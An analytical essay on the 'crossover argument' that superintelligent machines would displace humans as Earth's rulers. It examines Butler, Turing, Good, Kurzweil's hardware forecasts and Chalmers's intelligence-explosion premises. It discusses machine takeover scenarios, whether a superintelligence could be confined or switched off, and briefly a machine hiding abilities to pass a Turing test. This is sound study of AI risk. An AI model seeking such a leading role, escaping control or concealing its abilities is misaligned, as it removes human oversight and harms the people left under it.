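# Would superintelligence leave humans ruling the planet? The crossover argument about machine dominance

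## What does the crossover argument claim?

According to the crossover argument, machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence, and machines will then take over the leading role people now have on Earth. The English author Samuel Butler made a version of the argument in 1863, and the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good made others in the 1950s and 1960s. The best-known modern versions come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

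Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison with other animals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) observes that people owe their dominant position to their brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. In his account, the human advantage in general intelligence was modest, but it compounded as each generation built on the achievements of earlier ones. The fate of gorillas now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Bostrom reasons that if machines came to exceed people in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend on the machines in the same way.

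The comparison combines several claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. For example, someone might expect machines to out-think people in every field and still expect people to remain in charge.

### Early versions

Butler wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* while living in New Zealand, soon after reading Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The Christchurch newspaper The Press printed it as a letter on 13 June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, and asked what creature would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth". He answered that people were building their own successors. Every day, he said, they gave machines more power and more of the self-regulating ability that would serve machines as intellect had served people.

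Butler put little weight on machines building better machines. He expected machines to depend on people for feeding, repair and reproduction for a very long time. They would gain power because people had an interest in improving them and spent more and more of their working lives tending them. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. His tone is satirical and his evidence thin, but he describes how people could lose supremacy by coming to depend on machines, without any machine having to seize it.

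In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) considered what would follow if thinking machines were possible. He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He thought they would soon surpass people, and that at some stage people would have to "expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler later developed the ideas of his letter.

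Turing was more careful about control in another talk of the same year, where he distinguished being surpassed by machines from losing control of them. He gave the talk on 15 May 1951 as one of five BBC broadcasts by British computing pioneers, whose transcripts Jones (2004) examines in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Turing argued that if the brain is a sort of machine, then a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain. This put him at odds with some of his colleagues, including Douglas Hartree, the Cambridge physicist who opened the series and told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". In a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing allowed that people might keep machines that think better than they do subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments,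 but said that even so "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

Good (1959) supplied the idea of runaway improvement in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. This might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described engineers first building a machine whose latent intelligence matched a small lizard's. For many times that cost they could probably match a human baby, and for a little more money, the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, and human scientists "might have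 to take a back seat". People would still be in charge, however, as Good wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such oracle, under the control of the United Nations. He guessed the date as 1978.

Later writers quote the argument as formulated in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

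James Barrat writes in Gizmodo that people who repeat this passage usually leave out two parts. The first is the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. The second is his condition that the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good seems to have lost confidence in both points. According to Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (Roanoke College has posted notes on it), Good later wanted to replace "survival" with "extinction" in the opening sentence and thought that people could not prevent a machine takeover.

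### The argument in five steps

Between them these texts contain all the parts of the argument, though no single one of them sets the parts out in order. In order, they are:

1. Machines reach human level, meaning that they can do about as well as an ordinary person across the range of intellectual tasks.
2. Machines surpass human level, so that they do better than the most capable people across that range.
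3. Improvement then speeds up, because machines take over the work of improving machines.
4. Greater intelligence brings greater power over what happens in the world.
5. Nothing keeps people in charge. Neither the way people build the machines nor the laws and institutions around them stop machines from taking the leading role.

Step 3 differs from the other steps because it concerns speed. If it fails, machines improve no faster after passing people than they did before, but they have still passed people. A machine that takes a century to become vastly more intelligent than any person ends up as capable as one that takes a week. Butler's version of the argument barely uses step 3.

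Speed does change how long people have to react. In what Bostrom calls a slow takeoff, where the rise from human level takes decades or centuries, governments can try one approach after another, train experts and negotiate treaties. If the rise takes hours or days, they have to rely on preparations already in place. Evidence against step 3 is therefore some reason to doubt step 5, though it does not refute it. But if improvement stopped altogether a little above human level, machines would be only slightly more capable than people, and the case for step 4 would be much weaker.

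Step 4 does not follow from step 2. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) lists the capacity to take over the world alongside the capacities to do science, to bring about peace and to be happy, and he regards it as a substantive question whether any of them grows with intelligence. Step 5 is partly a claim about what people will do. Turing and Good both proposed ways to make it false, Turing with a power switch and Good with the United Nations.

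Many writers call the intelligence explosion "the singularity". The philosopher David Thorstad counts Good, Chalmers, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the defenders of what he calls the singularity hypothesis. Bostrom avoids the word because he thinks writers have used it in too many senses. In any of those senses, it covers less than the crossover argument, since an intelligence explosion could happen with people still in charge.

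### What the terms mean

For this argument, Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, which for a machine means its outputs. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could reproduce everything a human brain does and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he thinks the dispute does not need to be settled first, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. For example, a machine that can plan a military campaign is just as dangerous to the other side if it has no inner experience.

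The argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. One can ask separately whether machines will overtake people in programming, scientific reasoning or persuasion. Here, "overtaking" means coming to exceed people in a stated ability or range of abilities. Chess programs, for example, overtook people decades ago, but only at chess.

Authors define human-level intelligence differently. Chalmers counts an AI as human-level if it matches the average person, and as surpassing humans if it exceeds the most intelligent person. Bostrom's baseline is a representative adult in a developed country in 2014, with the usual information sources and technological aids. He fixes the year so that later gains in human ability don't change the baseline. He also describes a much higher threshold, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, which a machine could fall well short of even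 if it surpassed every individual person.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains of interest. Chalmers roughly describes it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system that outperforms every mathematician at mathematics but cannot run a business or read a political situation is not a superintelligence.

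The leading role is the final say over what happens on Earth at large scale. Humans have this role now in relation to other animals. Humans do not control every animal, and diseases and storms still kill people, but people decide whether to keep or clear a forest, and the gorillas living in it have no part in the decision.

In Bostrom's book, "crossover" means something narrower than the whole argument. It is the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from work that others do on it. "Self-improvement crossover" is a clearer name for this point, which need not coincide with machines overtaking people. Bostrom describes a possible system that is below human level in most respects but is skilled at coding and AI research. Such a system might drive its own improvement before it overtook people at much else. Machines might also surpass people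 in every science while human engineers still did most of the work of improving them, perhaps because people had decided to keep doing that work themselves.

### Who would rule

If machines do surpass people, there are four broad ways things could turn out:

- People rule. The machines are more capable, but people keep the final say, as they would with Good's oracle under the United Nations.
- People merged with machines rule. They enhance their brains, or move their minds onto computers, and so keep pace with the machines.
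- Machines lead and treat people well.
- Machines lead and harm or remove people. This need not involve any hostility. Chalmers points out that if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

If the crossover argument succeeds, it leads to one of the last two. Which one depends on what the machines aim at, and none of the five steps is about their aims.

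Machines could treat humans kindly while ruling over them. In his letter, Butler expected man to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and he thought people would probably be better off that way than in their present wild state. A well-kept dog has regular meals, a warm bed and a vet, but it has no say in where it lives, whether it has puppies or whether its owner gives it away.

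Chalmers divides the possibilities slightly differently, into four options for people in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are: "extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration". Integration, which he prefers, is the merger of people with machines. Inferiority covers life under machines that lead, including machines that value human happiness above all else, and he thinks that even then being their peers would be much better. Under isolation, people and machines have little or nothing to do with each other, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. People might then run their own affairs, but only as long as the machines left them alone. His list does not include unenhanced people in charge of superintelligent machines, although he does discuss building machines that value obeying human commands.

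Of the three modern authors, only Bostrom argues for all five steps. Kurzweil, who in 2005 forecast human-level AI by 2030, defends steps 1 to 3 but expects people to merge with the machines, so he predicts the second outcome rather than a loss of the leading role. Chalmers defends steps 1 to 3 provided that no disaster, ban or lack of will intervenes. He leaves steps 4 and 5 largely open, though he doubts that anyone could keep a superintelligence confined. Bostrom gives no firm date for step 1 and treats step 5 as a danger that people may still be able to avert, because they will be the ones building the machines.

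## Why did Kurzweil expect machines to overtake people, and people to merge with them?

Kurzweil based his forecast mainly on the falling price of computation. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. A much larger change, which he calls the Singularity, would follow in 2045. He expected people to keep the leading role because they would extend their own brains with the same machines.

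### The law of accelerating returns

According to Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", progress speeds up because people use each generation of a technology to make the next one. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives computers as an example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they were using computer workstations, which worked out many details of the next design.

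The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains a simple model of this feedback. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W. He also assumes that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. He then adds that the resources people put into computing have also grown exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself keep rising. He calls this pattern double exponential growth.

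The weak point is Kurzweil's assumption that c₂ is constant. It implies that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, so discoveries never get harder to make.

His historical data fit the model. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reports that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. In *Celebrating* (2020), a set of essays reissued for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil describes how this growth continued as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. Transistors took over from vacuum tubes when engineers could not make the tubes any smaller and still keep the vacuum. He counts Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors on a chip, as the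 fifth stage of this longer trend, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil starts by estimating the computing power of a human brain. He takes a small part of the nervous system that engineers have imitated, looks at how much computation the imitation needs, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in the retina. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons that do this work, which suggests roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the brain. Estimates based on hearing and on the cerebellum came to about 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be conservative. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹, but he thinks a machine could do what a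 brain does without that detail.

The rest is multiplication:

1. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, perform 10²⁶ in total.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all those brains together.
3. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
4. The machines that people make in 2045 will therefore perform about 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains.

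The arithmetic is correct, but Kurzweil's dates and figures are not quite consistent. In the main text, $1,000 buys the equivalent of one human brain by around 2020, but in the appendix this happens in 2023. The appendix also gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys the equivalent of all human brains. Its formula yields only about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045, so the machines made that year would have about 24 million times humanity's computing capacity, not a billion times. Kurzweil also says in one place that the world spends $100 billion a year on computing and in another that it already spends about a trillion. Because the exponential curve is so steep, these differences shift the dates by only a few years.

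Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the threshold for the Singularity is harder to defend. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI forecasting researchers at AI Impacts, reconstructs his calculation and notes that, on his figures, each year's new machines would match all human brains by the early 2030s. Kurzweil says this expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the mid-2040s milestone would be disruptive but this one would not, and suggests that a billion makes more sense as an upper bound. The 2045 date therefore depends partly on the threshold Kurzweil chose.

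### How fast hardware would have to improve

Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 is a ten-billion-fold gain, or about 33 doublings. Price-performance (the computing power that a dollar buys) would have to double every nine months on average to achieve this between 2020 and 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that price-performance rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, which is about 31 doublings in 47 years. His forecast needs slightly more doublings in about half the time.

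Recent measurements show still slower progress. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combined sales and price data for 24 kinds of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025. It found that performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The estimate covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by just 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But comparing Nvidia's GB300 with its P100 of 2016 also gives a doubling time of roughly 1.7 years, since the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the graphics processors used in machine learning.

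| Basis | Time per doubling | Time for 33 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2045 calculation | 9 months | 25 years |
| Kurzweil's estimate of the current rate in 2005 | 12 months | 33 years |
| Kurzweil's estimate of the current rate in 2024 | 16 months | 44 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 56 years |
| Epoch AI, earlier study of machine-learning processors | 2.07 years | 68 years |

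Hardware is also behind schedule in absolute terms. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second. One calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as sixteen bit-operations, so this figure overstates the number of calculations. It is still about a seventh of what Kurzweil expected by 2020. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045 from there, price-performance would have to double about every six and a half months.

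Hardware seems very unlikely to reach Kurzweil's figure for 2045 at anything like the present rate, but machines would still overtake people in raw computing power if price-performance kept growing at 49 percent a year and the world spent $10¹² on computing in 2045. On Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, that year's new machines would perform roughly thirty times as many calculations as all human brains, or about twice as many if each calculation uses 16 bits. Both leads are far smaller than Kurzweil's billion-fold one.

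Kurzweil's assumption about spending has held up better. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion for AI chips in 2025, five times the 2023 total, and AI chips are only part of the world's spending on computing. Performance per dollar slightly more than doubled over the same two years, so the growth in computing power came more from higher spending than from cheaper chips.

Slower growth also means that errors in the brain estimate shift the predicted date further. Kurzweil wrote that if he had underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. At a doubling every 1.7 years, the same error would delay it by about seventeen years.

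### Can the trend continue?

In his opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), Kurzweil uses a story about a lake to show how exponential growth takes people by surprise. Lily pads on the lake double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. When he returns a few weeks later, they have covered the whole lake and killed his fish. One objection is that many processes that start out exponential level off in an S-curve, as the lily pads do once they have covered the lake.

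Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows such a curve, but argues that the overall trend continues because a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He also accepts that physics sets a final limit, but thinks it is very far away. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

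This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that physics will stop progress soon, but a much weaker argument for a date. We can't infer from Lloyd's limit how quickly engineers will approach it, and the next technology might arrive twenty years late or cost too much. Kurzweil's evidence that a successor arrives on time is a handful of past transitions.

Another objection is that he cherry-picked his examples. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes this charge and notes that many technologies have broken his law. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Lists of historical milestones have a similar problem. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so the gaps between milestones will tend to shrink towards the present on almost any list.

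Kurzweil points to more than forty graphs from many fields. He accepts that nobody can predict which project or company will succeed, but he compares technology to a gas, which follows reliable laws as a whole even though the path of each molecule is unpredictable. He also applies the law mainly to information technology, which would exclude airliners. How widely the law applies then depends on his further claim that everything important will eventually become information technology. The charge of cherry-picking weakens the general law more than the 2045 calculation, which only requires the price of computing to keep falling.

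### Human level by 2029

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is separate from his forecast for 2045 and requires much less powerful hardware. In 1999 he first predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges question a machine and some people by text and try to tell which is which. He has a bet about this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he describes as much harder than other versions of the test. In 2005 he expected affordable hardware to match the brain by about 2020 and the software to take roughly another decade.

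Kurzweil thought that machines would overtake people almost as soon as they matched human abilities. Electronic circuits are at least a million times faster than the connections between neurons. Machines also remember accurately and can copy what they learn. Kurzweil's company spent years training one computer to recognise speech, after which any other computer could load the result in seconds, whereas every child has to learn a language from the beginning. In 2024 he added that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test, because a person who solved any mathematics problem instantly would not seem human. Once machines can pass the test, he expects them to redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles.

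Without a useful program, a fast computer can do nothing that people would call clever, and Kurzweil himself calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. In 2005 he expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year, and he expected researchers to have effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. He argued that the task was manageable because the human genome, once compressed, holds no more than about 100 million bytes of distinct information, and the brain's initial design must fit within that.

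AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil only shows this understanding growing quickly in some sense. He never measures how many years it will take, so he cannot show that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that extrapolating from hardware was therefore a poor guide.

Later developments partly support both sides. The large language models that Kurzweil cites in 2024 are artificial neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data. They are only loosely modelled on the brain and did not come from scans of it. But they worked in large part because hardware was cheap. Kurzweil recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, told him that adding more layers would overcome its limitations. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than researchers had until the 2010s. Kurzweil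 was wrong about where the software would come from, and the bottleneck that Chalmers described was real, but more computing power did help researchers get past it. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had also moved to 2029.

### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil thinks people will keep the leading role because he counts those who have merged with machines as people. In 2005 he described robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay the same size while the machine part doubled every year, so the machine part would predominate during the 2030s. He thinks people are human because they try to extend their reach beyond present limits, and he expects no distinction between human and machine after the Singularity.

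The 2024 book keeps this idea and both dates. It predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, to computers in the cloud, making AI an extension of people rather than a competitor. By 2045, they will have extended their minds by a factor of many millions. The main change is in the supporting figures. Kurzweil now says that computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months and that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much as in 2005. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000. He nevertheless writes that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity".

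According to a review from the Cato Institute, Kurzweil also lists three specific dangers of AI: people may use it to harm others, its makers may give it instructions that do not match what they want, and the methods it learns may lead to behaviour that nobody wanted. The last two matter for the merger because Kurzweil expects engineers to develop the brain connections with the help of superhuman AI, so that AI has to come first. For some years, people with ordinary brains would share the world with machines more capable than they are, and the merger could not yet keep people in charge.

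The technology is also still far from what Kurzweil predicted. In 2026 brain implants are still medical devices that can let a person with paralysis move a cursor or a deaf person hear, but none lets anyone think through a harder problem than before. This does not prove Kurzweil wrong, since his date is the 2030s. But carrying signals in and out of the brain is very different from adding layers of neocortex, and no one will learn how to build those layers from faster chips alone.

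Chalmers argues that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run will probably have to give up their "biological core entirely". Kurzweil's own figures support this, since he says neurons work at a few hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion. Suppose engineers succeed in giving someone an implant that can draw up a thousand business plans in a second. If she reads each plan before approving it, a competitor run entirely by machines will act long before she does, but if she approves them unread, the machine is making the decisions.

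Replacing the biological part would remove the delay, but it raises the question of whether the person would survive. Chalmers argues that consciousness would probably last through a gradual replacement of neurons by devices that did the same job. He finds it hard to believe that consciousness would vanish with one particular neuron, and implausible that it would slowly fade. Kurzweil leaves the question of identity unresolved. In one of the reissued essays, he says that a perfect copy of him would not be him, and that gradual replacement has the same result as copying him and destroying the original. But he also notes that his body replaces its own material all the time.

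There is still a case for trying to merge with machines. Chalmers thinks enhanced people would probably keep their basic values, so a world run by them would be more familiar, and perhaps less risky, than one run by machines that people designed from scratch. But this would protect only those who took part. Kurzweil says that unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow technical progress after the Singularity, and he asks whether psychological and cultural forces will make people cautious about merging. Anyone who refused, or could not afford it, would live under minds far more capable than their own, whether or not those minds had once been human.

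## Does Chalmers's argument show that superintelligence will come?

Chalmers's case for superintelligence does not depend on the price of computing or on a particular date. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers sets it out as three premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. He calls human-level machines "AI", machines above the most intelligent person "AI+", and superintelligence "AI++". The argument runs:

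1. Equivalence: AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Conclusion: AI++ will therefore exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" covers both periods together, so it also means within centuries. His argument could therefore be right even if Kurzweil is wrong by a hundred years. Chalmers's own guess in 2010 was more definite. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

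A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war that ended computer research would be a defeater, and so would a ban that everyone obeyed. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. If no designer had the capacity to make anything much cleverer than a person, his argument would be unsound, even with the qualification "absent defeaters".

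After Awret and Chalmers agreed on a symposium about Chalmers's paper (Awret, 2012), the Journal of Consciousness Studies published 26 commentaries. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counts about four that endorse the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely, about eleven that lean that way or discuss it sympathetically, three that are mildly sceptical, and about seven that are wholeheartedly sceptical. His count leaves out the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. Awret invited many of the contributors, so the count is a poor guide to what experts in general believed. Chalmers also notes that only three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail.

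### Reaching human level

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise is that people could emulate a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough that the simulation behaves roughly as the brain does. Chalmers takes the brain to be a machine, meaning that it has parts that interact according to laws. He thinks people will eventually be able to emulate this machine because they keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. Since he measures intelligence by behaviour, a successful emulation would be AI.

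J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus have argued that ordinary computation cannot reproduce human thought, but Chalmers points out that AI need not be an ordinary computer. If neurons exploit some unusual physical process, engineers could exploit it too. A critic would have to claim that something non-mechanical affects what the brain does and that nobody could emulate it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for the kind the critic would need.

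Several commentators thought Chalmers had underestimated how hard it would be to emulate a brain. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky argued that the brain may be too complex to emulate. Others feared that an emulation would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could put the system in a robot, or simulate its surroundings as well. He guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, might need another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and could take a third century for bodies and environments. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates", but they show that his "before long" can mean centuries. Someone who thinks brain emulation is hopeless for the next fifty years can still accept the premise.

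His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster.

The trouble with this argument is that people would find that they had evolved, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who asked how easily such intelligence evolves would still be living on one of those rare planets. The fact that people evolved does not alone show that evolving them was easy.

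How serious this is depends on an unsettled question about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Suppose one of these people learns that her room is among the first ten. Under the "self-sampling assumption", she reasons as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, so she thinks heads a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the "self-indication assumption", she also treats her own existence as evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by a factor of a hundred, which brings her back to even odds.

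Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption will be almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because easier evolution would produce vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that such a person should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this is true, even despite overwhelming contrary evidence. They recognise that some readers will object to concluding so much from the mere fact that they exist.

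Without that assumption, the evidence has to come from biology. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved memory and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever independently. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find it in other lineages. These cases are therefore evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to something like a crow without extraordinary luck.

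The timing of human evolution also suggests that it didn't depend on extreme luck. Earth will probably stay habitable for up to about another billion years. If human intelligence had required hundreds of wildly improbable steps in sequence, the few planets where it evolved would usually have reached it near the end of their habitable period. In one model with just seven such steps, only 21 percent of those planets would have reached it as early as Earth did. The same reasoning makes it likely that at most one such step happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. But nervous systems evolved only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so luck could still have played a large part in the origin of nervous systems or in the later step to human intelligence.

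Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether engineers could rerun evolution on computers. They estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, with 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although their own inputs seem to put the low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

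Chalmers largely accepted these points. He is fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, but he decided to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation. In practice, AI developers have mostly used machine learning, which his paper mentions as one of several possible routes. The equivalence premise does not depend on which route they take.

### Going beyond human level

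Chalmers defends the extension premise by arguing that people will make AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He says biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it would not give us more intelligent babies.

Brain emulation has the same problem. Making an emulation of someone's brain more accurate brings it closer to that person, and once it matches them, more accuracy can't improve it. This leaves a gap in the argument, since emulation is Chalmers's main reason for expecting AI. He responds that emulation would speed up the search for another method. Researchers could run emulated brains faster or in large groups, alter them, and learn from the results how thinking works. Machine learning is more straightforward because researchers can improve the learning algorithm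 and train the system for longer.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, and according to Awret he also argued that hardware breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable. Chalmers replied that the extension premise requires only a small improvement. A method that stopped working a little above the level of the most intelligent person would still produce AI+.

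This seems right. Anyone who accepts that machines can match people but rejects the extension premise has to believe that human intelligence lies at or very near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can build. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just there. In Chalmers and Dennett's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers describes the hundred billion or so humans who have lived as occupying "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds.

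### From AI+ to AI++

The amplification premise is much more ambitious, because AI++ has to exceed the most intelligent person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Chalmers argues for it by mathematical induction, showing that each step in a series guarantees the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its maker, and δ the amount by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀. AI₂ is a machine that AI₁ creates and that is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, AI₃ is related to AI₂ in the same way, and so on. If each machine can create the next, then absent defeaters the series continues and, after enough steps, reaches AI++.

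The argument depends on whether each machine can create the next. Chalmers supports this step with what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10 percent more intelligent than AI₀, it should be able to design a system at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best AI₀ could design. Since AI₀ could design AI₁, that system would be at least 10 percent more intelligent than AI₁.

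Suppose that AI++ needs a hundred times human intelligence, which is the figure Chalmers uses as an example. With a gain of 10 percent in every generation, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the total never rises more than about 21 percent above the start, however many generations follow. The result is very sensitive to small departures from proportionality:

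| Gain in each generation, starting at 10 percent | Where intelligence ends up |
|---|---|
| The same every time | 100 times the start after 49 generations, and still rising |
| 98 percent of the previous gain | Levels off at about 130 times the start |
| 95 percent of the previous gain | Levels off at about 7 times the start |
| Half the previous gain | Levels off at about 1.2 times the start |

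Gains that shrink by 2 percent per generation would still lead to AI++ on this measure. If they shrink by 5 percent, machines would fall far short of AI++ but would still be several times as intelligent as any person, which offers little reassurance to people worried about control.

The figures are meaningful only if the scale used to measure intelligence is meaningful. On a logarithmic scale, like the one used for earthquakes, a hundredfold increase adds two points. Chalmers recognises that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match people's intuitive sense of how far apart minds are. But there is no agreed scale for scoring a mouse, a physicist and a machine, so nobody can check whether successive gains are proportionate.

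As for "soon after", Chalmers expects AI+ to run on hardware much faster than the brain. He also describes an extreme case in which each generation is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast as the last. If the first redesign takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so the infinite series finishes within four years. This could not happen, because by the forty-ninth generation the machines would run more than 500 trillion times as fast as at the start, and Chalmers accepts that physics imposes limits. His more cautious version is "within decades".

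### Do better minds design proportionately better minds?

Chalmers uses the term "structural obstacle" for anything that would make the proportionality thesis fail, and he thinks diminishing returns are the most serious one. His main reason for optimism is that a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would probably bring breakthroughs, and with them a gain of well over 10 percent in the next generation. As a historical example, he says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

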